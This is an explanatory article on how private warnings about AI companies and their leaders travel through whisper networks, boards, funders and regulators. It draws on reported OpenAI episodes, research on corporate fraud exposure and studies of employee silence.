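# How private warnings about AI organizations and their leaders reach or fail to reach decision-makers

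## What a private warning is and the routes it can take

A private warning is negative information about an organization or its leader that someone passes on without making it public. It can be a remark to a friend who is weighing a job offer, a memo to a director or a confidential tip to a regulator. It can have an effect only if it reaches a decision-maker, meaning a person or body able to act on it, such as a director, funder, investor, chief executive or regulator. Private warnings preceded the fall of the energy trader Enron, the blood-testing company Theranos, the German payments company Wirecard and Bernard Madoff's investment firm. In AI, people have privately warned about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who funded AI safety work.

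One private warning at OpenAI came as a question. Tasha McCauley, then a board member, was leaving a meeting when an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had released an early version of ChatGPT there before completing a required safety review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the release. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the exchange in *The New Yorker* in 2026, and thezvi reprints the passage in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on their article.

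The employee told a director, not a newspaper. Public whistleblowing makes an accusation to everyone, including the accused, who can then respond. Someone who gives a private warning chooses who hears it, and the accused may never learn of it. In law, however, the word "whistleblower" can also cover people who report privately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, pays whistleblowers for tips. According to its annual report (SEC, 2021), the law forbids its staff, with some exceptions, to reveal who sent them. Such a tip is a private warning, at least until the agency brings a case.

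### Five stages and how each one fails

Five stages lie between the event and any remedy: someone notices a problem, someone speaks up, others pass the warning on, a recipient judges and investigates it, and someone acts. A warning can skip a stage. For example, the employee who stopped McCauley didn't need anyone to pass the warning on.

Noticing a problem is hard because an insider usually sees only one piece of it, and one piece rarely looks serious. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who sat on its board, gathered about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman should not run the company. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to help found its rival Anthropic, kept notes of his own. Farrow and Marantz found no single piece of conclusive proof in either collection. They describe a build-up of alleged deceptions, such as offering the same job to two people, any of which might seem minor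 on its own. Warnings typically fail at this stage because several people each hold a piece and nobody puts the pieces together.

At the next stage, a warning can fail because the person with the concern stays silent or waits a long time to speak. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before he and other directors removed Altman in November 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A junior engineer has much less power than Sutskever, who had a vote on the board.

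A private warning loses details and doubts as people pass it on, and the last listener gets only a secondhand report, a claim from someone who did not witness what it describes. A warning can also reach a person who has a reason to stop it and go no further. OpenAI's board ordinarily learned about safety reviews from the chief executive, which is why McCauley heard about India from somebody else.

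Recipients often dismiss warnings. Erika Cheung, who worked at Theranos, took her concerns about failed quality controls to the chief operating officer, Ramesh Balwani, and to a director, the former Secretary of State George Shultz. She resigned after finding both men unreceptive, according to the law firm Proskauer. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, later conceded on the witness stand that every issue Cheung had raised was correct. Recipients can also believe a false warning, and a person may then lose a job or a grant over a charge they never had the chance to rebut. If recipients believed more of what they heard, they would catch more frauds but also harm more innocent people.

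Even a recipient who accepts the facts may do nothing. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping far more capable AI under control. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between one and two percent. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. As reported, she told him to stop pressing, saying the promise had never been realistic, and did not dispute his complaint. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year.

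### The routes

A private warning can take several routes. A whisper network is an informal chain of people who privately tell one another whom or what to be wary of. A funder back-channel is private talk in which donors or investors learn about an organization they support, or tell one another about it. Board reporting means giving information to directors, whether the chief executive does it or someone goes around the chief executive. An internal reporting channel is a procedure, often a hotline or a written policy, that staff use to raise concerns inside the organization. A warning can also go to a neutral third party such as an information escrow, which holds a report and releases it only when a set condition is met, for example when a second report names the same person. Finally, the speaker can go to regulators or the press.

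| Route | Who hears | What protects the speaker | What tends to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper network | Friends, colleagues, possible recruits | Trust, and the lack of a written record | The original witness, the details, and everyone outside the circle |
| Funder back-channel | Donors, investors and their staff | The funder's discretion | The accused person's answer, and often the reason for a refusal to fund |
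| Board reporting | Directors | The directors' discretion | Whatever the chief executive leaves out on the way |
| Internal reporting channel | Managers, lawyers, compliance staff, sometimes directors | Company policy and, for some reports, the law | Independence, if the recipients answer to the accused |
| Neutral third party | The holder, then whoever the rules name | Anonymity, or the company of other accusers | Time, since a lone report may wait for a match that never comes |
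| Regulator or press | Officials, or journalists and then the public | Law in the case of regulators, a promise of confidentiality in the case of journalists | Control over what happens next |

People often use several of these routes at once, or one after another as each fails. The informal routes hide the speaker fairly well but give a decision-maker little to check. A written complaint can be checked, but the organization can also try to identify its author.

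Legal protection is patchy along all of these routes. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, note that many statutes cover only reports of lawbreaking, and they call protection for disclosures to the public unprecedented in the United States. A formal reporting channel does not guarantee attention either. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts roughly 27,000 tips in the year, about 12,000 of them from two individuals, and awards to 48 people. These figures give an idea of how many other tips a good one arrives with, but they do not give a success rate, because the awards may be for tips from other years.

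### Who can remove or restrain the leader of an AI company

The board of directors has the clearest power, since it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not keep him from returning. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, attributes his return to the directors' failure to persuade executives and employees that he should go. The board formally needed nobody's consent, but in practice it needed the support of the staff, who could leave.

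Staff had used that leverage before. According to *New Yorker* passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI executives had years earlier discussed playing national governments off against one another for funding, and dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he was not serious about it. The same article describes a more private check on Altman, who agreed when he took the top job that he would resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three men confirm the pact, though Brockman calls it informal. The board was somewhat alarmed when it later learned of the pact, because the directors had thought it was up to them whether Altman stayed.

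Some AI companies also answer to a parent organization. Google DeepMind answers to the management of Alphabet, and OpenAI answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 26 percent of the company and controls it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, of whom only two do not also sit on the company's. One of the two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. A director on both boards may still be independent, meaning that they are not an executive and have no material tie to the leaders. But an employee who gets nowhere with the company's board and turns to the nonprofit will mostly be appealing to the same people.

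Investors can refuse further money and bargain for contract terms. As an early deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei discovered that it let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. He had wanted to preserve OpenAI's founding promise that it might one day join forces with a rival to make AI safe, and he thought the new term gutted it. Such a veto gives an investor strong power over the company's strategy, but it is not clear that an investor would use it against a chief executive whose conduct worried the staff, particularly while the business was growing.

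Donors have less leverage. They can withhold their next gift, which matters to a small charity but hardly at all to a company that raises tens of billions of dollars elsewhere. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early days as a nonprofit, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). He later sued over its shift to a for-profit business and, Bloomberg Government reported, pushed for the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI called the suit an attempt by Musk, who runs his own AI company, to undermine a competitor. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

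Regulators mostly restrain companies through conditions and penalties. Christiano's seat came from one such condition. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow its restructuring, and in October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that required one more director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. The SEC can act if a company misleads investors. These regulators don't work inside the laboratories, so they need someone to tell them what to investigate.

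### Why outsiders depend on insiders

That dependence is greater in AI than in most industries. Ganz and Koch argue that employees are much better placed than any regulator to spot a danger, because the technology changes quickly and few people outside the companies understand it or the culture that produces it. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), goes further, saying that many risks will be visible only to people inside. Koch founded AIWI, so these are not two independent opinions, and an organization that supports whistleblowers has reason to stress their importance. The argument still holds, because outsiders can test a product once a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) releases it, but they cannot see which safety review the company skipped beforehand or how much computing power a safety team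 really received.

Directors can be outsiders in this sense too. Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board with McCauley, said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on multiple occasions, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. Fortune (2024) reported her claim and OpenAI's reply, in which the company said it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject and pointed to the independent review that followed the crisis.

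As the India episode shows, skipping a company's own safety review may break no law. An AI researcher who sees a rushed test may therefore have a serious worry but no violation to report, whereas an accountant who finds forged invoices knows roughly what the offence is and which agency handles it. This probably pushes many AI researchers' worries towards the informal routes.

### Who in fact uncovers corporate fraud

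AI companies are too few and too young for statistics, so the best evidence on who brings bad news to light comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those involving companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that looked frivolous, which left 216 cases. The fraud in these cases is described as alleged because such suits nearly always settle before a verdict. For each case, they read about 800 news items to work out who started the exposure.

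In 64 of the 216 cases it was the company's own management or board, most often after a change of managers or in a financial crisis. The other 152 cases came out through somebody else:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 13% |
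| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees expose more fraud than any other group, but not by much, and the bodies with a formal duty to catch it do poorly. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the size of settlements and fines, the media's share rose to nearly a quarter.

Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where a federal law gives people who expose false claims on the government 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Few AI safety concerns involve false claims on the government, so people who raise them are more likely to suffer at work than to receive this reward. The whistleblower stayed unnamed in 45 percent of the employee cases. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent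 said that they lost their jobs, quit under duress or saw their duties change significantly.

The study undercounts private warnings, and it acknowledges most of this limitation. It credits whoever set off the public revelations, so it attributes Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* and not to Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the reporter gets the credit. A warning that led a board to stop a fraud early would not appear at all. The 17 percent credited to employees is therefore a minimum, and their true share may be much higher. Ganz and Koch cite a 2018 law review article in which whistleblowers surfaced 40 percent of fraud and internal audits 16.5 percent, but that figure for whistleblowers doesn't show how far 17 percent is too low, because the two figures don't share a sample or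 a test of who came first.

SEC records offer some evidence of how often people raise a concern internally before taking it to a regulator. About 60 percent of the people who received the agency's whistleblower awards in fiscal 2021 were current or former insiders of the organization they reported. More than 75 percent of those insiders had first raised the matter internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it. AIWI overstates this share by giving it as three-quarters of all award recipients, when the SEC's figures establish only that it was at least about 45 percent. The SEC has since stopped publishing the figure, according to JD Supra.

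It also describes an unusual set of people. They persisted, their tips led to successful enforcement, and they knew that the SEC may raise an award for someone who reported internally. An employee whose company fixed the problem would have had no reason to write to the agency, and one who gave up after a manager showed no interest would not have written either. At most of the companies whose insiders did win awards, someone in a position of responsibility knew about the problem, or had at least heard the allegation, before the regulator did.

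## Why people who know something stay silent or soften it

Someone who raises a problem at work bears most of the cost of doing so, while most of the benefit usually goes to other people. A simple comparison describes the choice. An employee has reason to speak if:

(chance that speaking changes the outcome × value of the change) > (chance of retaliation × its cost) + social cost

Retaliation is harm, such as dismissal or a legal threat, done to someone because they raised a concern. Social consequences are the effects on the speaker's relationships and reputation even if nobody retaliates, such as a manager becoming less friendly or a reputation for being difficult. The value of the change to the employee can be measured as the most money they would give up to bring it about.

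### A worked example

Engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, according to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch. An engineer at a frontier developer who earns $560,000 a year, half in cash and half in shares, might have two years' worth of unvested shares, which the company has promised but will hand over only if the engineer stays. Dismissal would then cost the engineer $560,000 in shares and, if finding a new job takes six months, $140,000 in salary, or $700,000 in all.

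The other numbers are invented. The engineer thinks speaking up carries a 10 percent chance of dismissal, and would pay $30,000 to avoid the unpleasantness of doing it. The engineer would give up $1 million to see the problem fixed, but thinks speaking up has only a 5 percent chance of fixing it. The expected benefit is then $50,000 and the expected cost $100,000, so the engineer stays silent despite caring a great deal about the problem.

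Each remedy that reformers propose changes one or more of these terms:

| What changes | Effect on the terms | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $50,000 | $100,000 | Silent |
| Independent investigators must reply by a deadline | Chance of changing the outcome rises from 5% to 15% | $150,000 | $100,000 | Speaks |
| The law makes the company restore lost shares | Cost of retaliation falls from $700,000 to $140,000 | $50,000 | $44,000 | Speaks |
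| Heavy penalties deter retaliation | Chance of retaliation falls from 10% to 5% | $50,000 | $65,000 | Silent |
| The team comes to treat criticism as normal | Social cost falls from $30,000 to $10,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | Silent |
| The engineer reports anonymously | Chance of retaliation falls to 3% and social cost to $5,000, but chance of changing the outcome falls to 2% | $20,000 | $26,000 | Silent |

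Different numbers would change which remedies work, so the table doesn't rank them. The row on restored shares also overstates that remedy's value, because it assumes prompt and certain payment. The US agency that handles retaliation claims in aviation took nearly four years to investigate the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). An engineer from abroad risks even more, since losing the job can mean losing the visa.

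If this engineer waits until the last shares have vested, dismissal costs only $140,000 and speaking up becomes just worthwhile. By then, though, the damage may have happened, and new share grants can prolong the wait. The Information reported that OpenAI once made even vested equity depend on signing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticize the company) on departure, so waiting for shares to vest gave less protection there. People also wait to collect evidence, which probably explains part of Ilya Sutskever's year of hesitation at OpenAI.

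The comparison includes only what the outcome is worth to the speaker. To the public, a 5 percent chance of preventing $1 billion of harm is worth $50 million, five hundred times this engineer's expected cost. That gap is a strong argument for laws that reduce the speaker's cost. But the comparison also leaves out the effect on the person accused, and anything that lowers the cost of speaking lowers it for mistaken and malicious speakers too.

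### Reluctance to carry bad news

People hold back bad news even when they did nothing to cause it and have no job at stake. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). They asked students who had come for an experiment to tell another participant to phone home about good or bad news. The students tended to say so when the news was good, but when it was bad they more often mentioned only the phone call. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

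In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News*, Bond and Anderson (1987) asked whether people hesitate to give bad news because it distresses them or because they worry about how they look. Participants told test-takers whether they had passed or failed. They took about twice as long to begin announcing a failure as a success when the test-taker could see them, but the difference disappeared when the test-taker couldn't. This points to a concern with appearances, and suggests that an honest warning may be easier to give in a written memo than in person. In *Breaking Good and Bad News*, Dibble and Levine (2010) also found that people delayed before giving bad news.

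The fear of being disliked for bringing bad news is justified. In the eleven experiments of *Shooting the Messenger* (2019), John, Blunden and Liu found that listeners disliked people who told them bad news, even when the messenger was clearly not responsible for it. The experiments used artificial, low-stakes situations, and the recipient was not the messenger's boss. People are probably more reluctant to speak up when the recipient is their boss.

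For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and 85 percent recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a superior. The sample was small and not random, so that percentage is no guide to how common silence is, but the reasons people gave are more informative. Interviewees most often mentioned the fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, followed by damage to a relationship and the feeling that speaking up was futile. They mentioned punishment less often than any of these. If that order holds elsewhere, a law against dismissal addresses only a minor part of what keeps people quiet.

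Three years earlier, Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational Silence* offered a theory, without new data, of how whole organizations fall silent. In their account, some managers dislike criticism and believe that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. These managers keep decisions at the top and build few ways for bad news to reach them. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. The managers then hear few complaints and take this as agreement. The employees' belief can outlast the managers who caused it, because people who stay silent don't find out whether a new manager would listen.

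Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. The best-known work on it, Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), used interviews, observation and questionnaires to study 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer discussed errors and asked for help more, and these habits were associated with better performance. *Psychological Safety*, a statistical review by Frazier and colleagues (2017), pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and found that safety was associated with more information sharing and learning. Most of this evidence is correlational, so feeling safe may lead teams to speak freely, but teams may also feel safe because they are doing well and have little bad news to share.

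*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that how often people speak up depends more on whether they think they have influence, while how often they withhold something depends more on whether they feel safe. An employee can offer ideas freely in every meeting and still hide a fact that would embarrass the chief executive. A company therefore learns little about what its staff are holding back by counting suggestions or pointing to lively internal debate.

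Researchers and lawyers disagree about whether futility or fear matters more. Ganz and Koch say the primary deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that no action will follow. A supplement to a 2011 survey of more than 4,000 employees, summarized by the law firm Davis Polk, supports them. Over a third of those who had seen misconduct told nobody, mainly because they thought nothing would change. White & Case's *2023 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2023) asked companies what discouraged employees from reporting, and fear of retaliation ranked slightly above the worry that nothing would be done, at 55 percent to 50 percent. These surveys cover the general workforce, and the order seems to depend on who answers. One reason to start with futility is that if speaking has no chance of changing anything, even someone fully protected from retaliation would face the social consequences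 for no expected benefit.

### How a warning weakens on the way up

Many people soften a warning instead of speaking plainly or staying silent. This lowers the risk to them but also the chance that anyone acts. The OpenAI employee who asked Tasha McCauley whether she knew about the breach in India gave a gentle warning without accusing anyone, and it worked because McCauley followed it up.

Softening adds up when a warning passes through several managers, even if none of them hides anything. One adds that the team is already looking into it, another cuts the technical detail, and each can defend the change. If each of four managers passed on 80 percent of the seriousness, about 41 percent would remain (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured seriousness this way.

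If each manager instead has an 80 percent chance of passing on the whole warning, about 41 percent of warnings arrive at full strength and the rest never arrive. That is better for a company whose directors act only on alarming news, because with steady softening every warning arrives at less than half strength and the directors may act on none of them. Sending warnings directly to the directors solves both problems.

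Some evidence suggests that real hierarchies behave like this. In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read compared managers' accounts of their own problems with their superiors' beliefs about those problems. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurate the superior's picture tended to be, especially where the manager didn't trust the superior. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. Feynman could not say whether the gap arose because warnings were softened on their way up or because managers wanted a reassuring number.

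Some of the loss is harmless. A manager who knows the context may be right to play down a junior colleague's alarm, and directors who received every worry at full strength would soon stop reading them. But managers also have a personal interest in playing down problems in their own departments, and directors can't easily tell good judgement from self-protection.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that several employees at frontier developers think their leaders have lost touch with how severe the safety risks are. Softened warnings may be part of the reason, but they can't be all of it. Sam Altman has publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI development, so he already knows about the general danger. Researchers also told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which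 is a conflict over priorities. Managers are more likely to filter out specific, embarrassing news, such as a test that a team skipped.

### When several people know

A problem that ten people know about often surfaces no sooner than one known to a single person. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students listened over an intercom to someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they alone could hear it, 85 percent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. *The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain et al., 2019) found a similar pattern among employees, who were less likely to raise an issue with a manager when they believed their colleagues knew about it too.

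People have less reason to report a problem when they expect a colleague to report it. If the engineer in the example thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a colleague will do so, the chance that their own report makes the difference falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, while the personal risk stays the same. If every colleague reasons this way, nobody reports. Most of the silent employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed said that their co-workers knew about the problem and felt just as unable to raise it.

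Five people who complain together are harder to dismiss as cranks, and harder to punish quietly, than one person alone, but they first have to find one another. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Boeing, where ten more employees went public after the whistleblower Joshua Dean died. Each whistleblower had seen hazards but didn't know about the others, and Wilson and colleagues argue that this let the company suppress and dismiss their complaints one at a time.

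AI staff have shown that they will speak out in large groups. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Senior executives also signed, which must have made signing much safer for everyone else. An employee complaining about one of those executives would not have that protection.

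### Why many small incidents are harder to report than one large one

A forged invoice takes one sentence to report, but a pattern of small deceptions may take seventy pages, as it did for Sutskever. The pattern can also go unnoticed when each employee sees only part of it. Suppose that one chief executive in a hundred is seriously dishonest, and that a certain kind of odd incident, such as a promise that two people remember differently, is twice as likely under a dishonest one. An employee who sees one such incident should raise their estimate of the chance that the chief executive is dishonest from 1 percent to about 2 percent. An employee who sees ten should raise it to about 91 percent. If ten employees see one incident each, they have the same evidence between them, but none of them has grounds for more than mild suspicion.

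The 91 percent figure holds only if the incidents are independent. Ten stories from one quarrel, or ten retellings of one event, provide little more evidence than a single incident. People building a case against a leader can easily forget this, which is one way an innocent person comes to look guilty.

An employee who has seen ten minor incidents can report each one as it happens or save them up. Reporting each one means straining relationships ten times over matters that look petty, and by the fifth the recipient may have decided that the complainer is the problem. Saving them up takes time and invites the question of why the employee said nothing before. The accused can also give an innocent explanation for each incident, and the recipient may never consider how unlikely it is that all of the explanations are true. Dated notes help because they let the recipient judge the whole pattern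 and check the individual incidents.

### What AI staff say about speaking up

Surveys of AI staff are much weaker evidence than the general research on silence, partly because frightened people are hard to sample. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent of them had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent named fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent named fear of losing equity.

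Despite the headline, the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who let an inflated product claim pass would count among the 82 percent. "AI workers" is also a far wider group than the staff of frontier developers. Before relying on these percentages, a reader would need to check how many people answered and how the agency found them.

Wilson and colleagues reported that AI employees either didn't know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation if they used them, based on an anonymous survey by Third Opinion, a service that AIWI runs. They supported this with quotations and promised figures later. One respondent expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." In its campaign for published whistleblowing policies, AIWI attributed the same sentence to an insider, so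 the two publications are not separate evidence. Subtle consequences are difficult to prove, and a law against dismissal may not cover them.

Not knowing the rules can also keep people silent. One employee believed that using a government channel would have breached a confidentiality agreement with the company. Another told AIWI that they knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." Asking how to report a concern hints that the employee has one. Publishing the policy is one of the easiest remedies, and it lets employees read the rules without giving themselves away. AIWI has campaigned for companies to do this, and The Information reported that one responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

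AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people use. To exclude outsiders without asking for names, AIWI recruits through routes that give some indication of who is answering, and includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It then removes contradictory responses. This design is more careful, but people who volunteer for a whistleblowing group's survey probably worry more about speaking up than their colleagues do.

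AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* follows 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. Sixteen were about AI safety, and most of the stories reached the public through journalists. The cases can't show how often people stay silent, because AIWI selected them and people who told nobody can't appear among them. They do suggest that many people who speak still fear being identified. That fear has some basis, since OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, emails and documents to compare them with news stories and identify possible leakers.

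The Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies on safety, found no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at OpenAI between its summer 2025 review and November 2025. This could mean that the company was treating critics better, or that employees had decided speaking wasn't worth the risk.

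## Whisper networks: what they carry and what they lose

People who are afraid to tell a manager about a problem often tell a friend, and a whisper network grows as friends pass the warning on. Nobody runs it or keeps a list of members, and people join when someone in it trusts them.

The term "whisper network" spread with the #MeToo movement in 2017, which drew attention to how women in many professions privately warned one another about men who harassed or abused people. They shared these warnings by word of mouth, in closed online groups and in spreadsheets, some of which later became public. These conversations also helped victims of the same man find one another and come forward together. In California, someone sexually harassed the lobbyist Adama Iwu at a political event while onlookers did nothing. When Iwu talked with friends in state politics, all of them had stories of their own.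 Iwu and a colleague, Samantha Corbin, then wrote an open letter that more than 140 people signed, including legislators and Capitol staff. The Boeing whistleblowers who didn't know about one another could not compare experiences in this way.

Whisper networks work best when the listener only has to decide whether to keep away from someone. A researcher who hears that a manager bullies junior staff can turn down a job under that manager without proof, because the researcher loses little if the rumor is false. A board that dismisses a chief executive over a false rumor loses a great deal, so it needs evidence it can check. A warning that is good enough for people in the network can therefore be useless to a decision-maker.

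### A small professional world

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them came to see advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and the movement has supplied much of the staff and funding for AI safety. The people involved often have both professional and personal ties to one another. A grantmaker may have worked with an applicant, share a house with the applicant's colleague and be married to someone at a rival organization.

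Close ties help a warning spread quickly, but they also give the accused an easy way to question the motives of whoever passed it on. Holden Karnofsky, for example, helped lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and sat on OpenAI's board. He is also the brother-in-law of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to a *New Yorker* passage quoted by thezvi. Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, had also been associated with Open Philanthropy. When Ilya Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked him about these connections one by one.

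Close personal and professional ties also make speaking up riskier. In a community where colleagues, funders and housemates overlap, one quarrel can endanger a person's job, next grant and home at once. An engineer who falls out with a manager at a large company can still go home to friends who have never heard of the manager.

### Who misses the warning, and what drops out of it

Newcomers usually miss the warnings that whisper networks carry. The warnings pass between friends, so people who have been in a field for years hear them before someone who arrived last month and knows nobody. A network can even shift harm onto newcomers. If everyone with good connections quietly refuses to work for a bad manager, the manager will fill the vacancies with people who haven't heard the warnings.

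Whisper networks work less well as a community grows, because it needs more warnings about its members but a smaller share of them know one another well enough to pass warnings on. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, wrote an internal memo about the money then flowing into effective altruism, especially from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. He warned that people could no longer be confident whether a stranger at one of the movement's conferences shared its aims or wanted some of its money. He feared a "market for lemons", an economist's term for a market in which bad products drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart.

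The details of a warning tend to disappear before its conclusion does. Aaron Swartz, a programmer, was in the first group of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, along with Sam Altman. Farrow and Marantz reported in their *New Yorker* profile of Altman that Swartz told friends not long before dying in 2013 that Altman could never be trusted. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a commentary on the profile, treats this as new information, which would mean that the warning took about thirteen years to reach the public. The reported remarks describe no incident, so a reader can't tell whether Swartz had caught Altman in a serious lie or simply disliked him. The commentary gives the warning weight anyway, because its writer knew Swartz and never knew him to lie. Members of a whisper network do much the same when they judge a claim by the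 person it came from.

Some of this loss is deliberate, because people remove details to protect the witness. "She misled the four of us in Tuesday's meeting" narrows the source to four people, so someone passing it on might say "she misled people about a test result" instead. Each detail removed makes the claim harder for the next person to check.

The accused person may notice only that invitations have stopped coming. Even someone who suspects a rumor can't answer it without knowing what they are accused of, and asking around may spread it further.

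Warnings rarely reach people with authority over the accused, because people confide in listeners who seem safe, and those with authority are often the accused's friends or backers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that even Peter Thiel, the first backer of one of Altman's investment funds, did not know for years how Altman came to leave Y Combinator.

### A claim about Y Combinator reaches OpenAI's directors

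The story of that departure eventually reached decision-makers, by a route that is unusually easy to trace because Sutskever testified about it. In 2023 he sent a long memo criticizing Altman to three OpenAI directors: Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One passage said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors". According to the memo, Altman had created chaos there, started many new projects and set people against each other.

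Sutskever hadn't witnessed any of this. He heard about it from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the memo attributed her information to a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever testified that he never asked Lightcap whether the story was true, because he "fully believed" what Murati told him. His testimony doesn't show how Lightcap knew, or that Murati had checked. The claim had therefore passed through three people before it reached the directors.

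The memo named the people in the chain, whose names are lost in most rumors. A director could have traced the claim back to Lightcap, who worked at the same company. Sutskever could have done so too, but didn't. He also passed on a damaging claim, again from Murati, about how Greg Brockman had left an earlier employer, without checking with Brockman. Asked why he hadn't, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. He didn't cite fear of discovery, though that might have been a reason to avoid such questions, since he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear if he learned of them.

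Another claim in the memo, also from Murati, had a much better source because she had heard Altman's words herself. It concerned whether a new model needed to go through OpenAI's internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's sworn testimony. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Jason Kwon, who appears in the memo as the lawyer concerned, was best placed to say what the legal team had decided, but Sutskever hadn't spoken to him either.

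A reader of the memo could easily have given both claims equal weight, since both came from a senior colleague Sutskever trusted. Sutskever said in 2025 that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. He now regards secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

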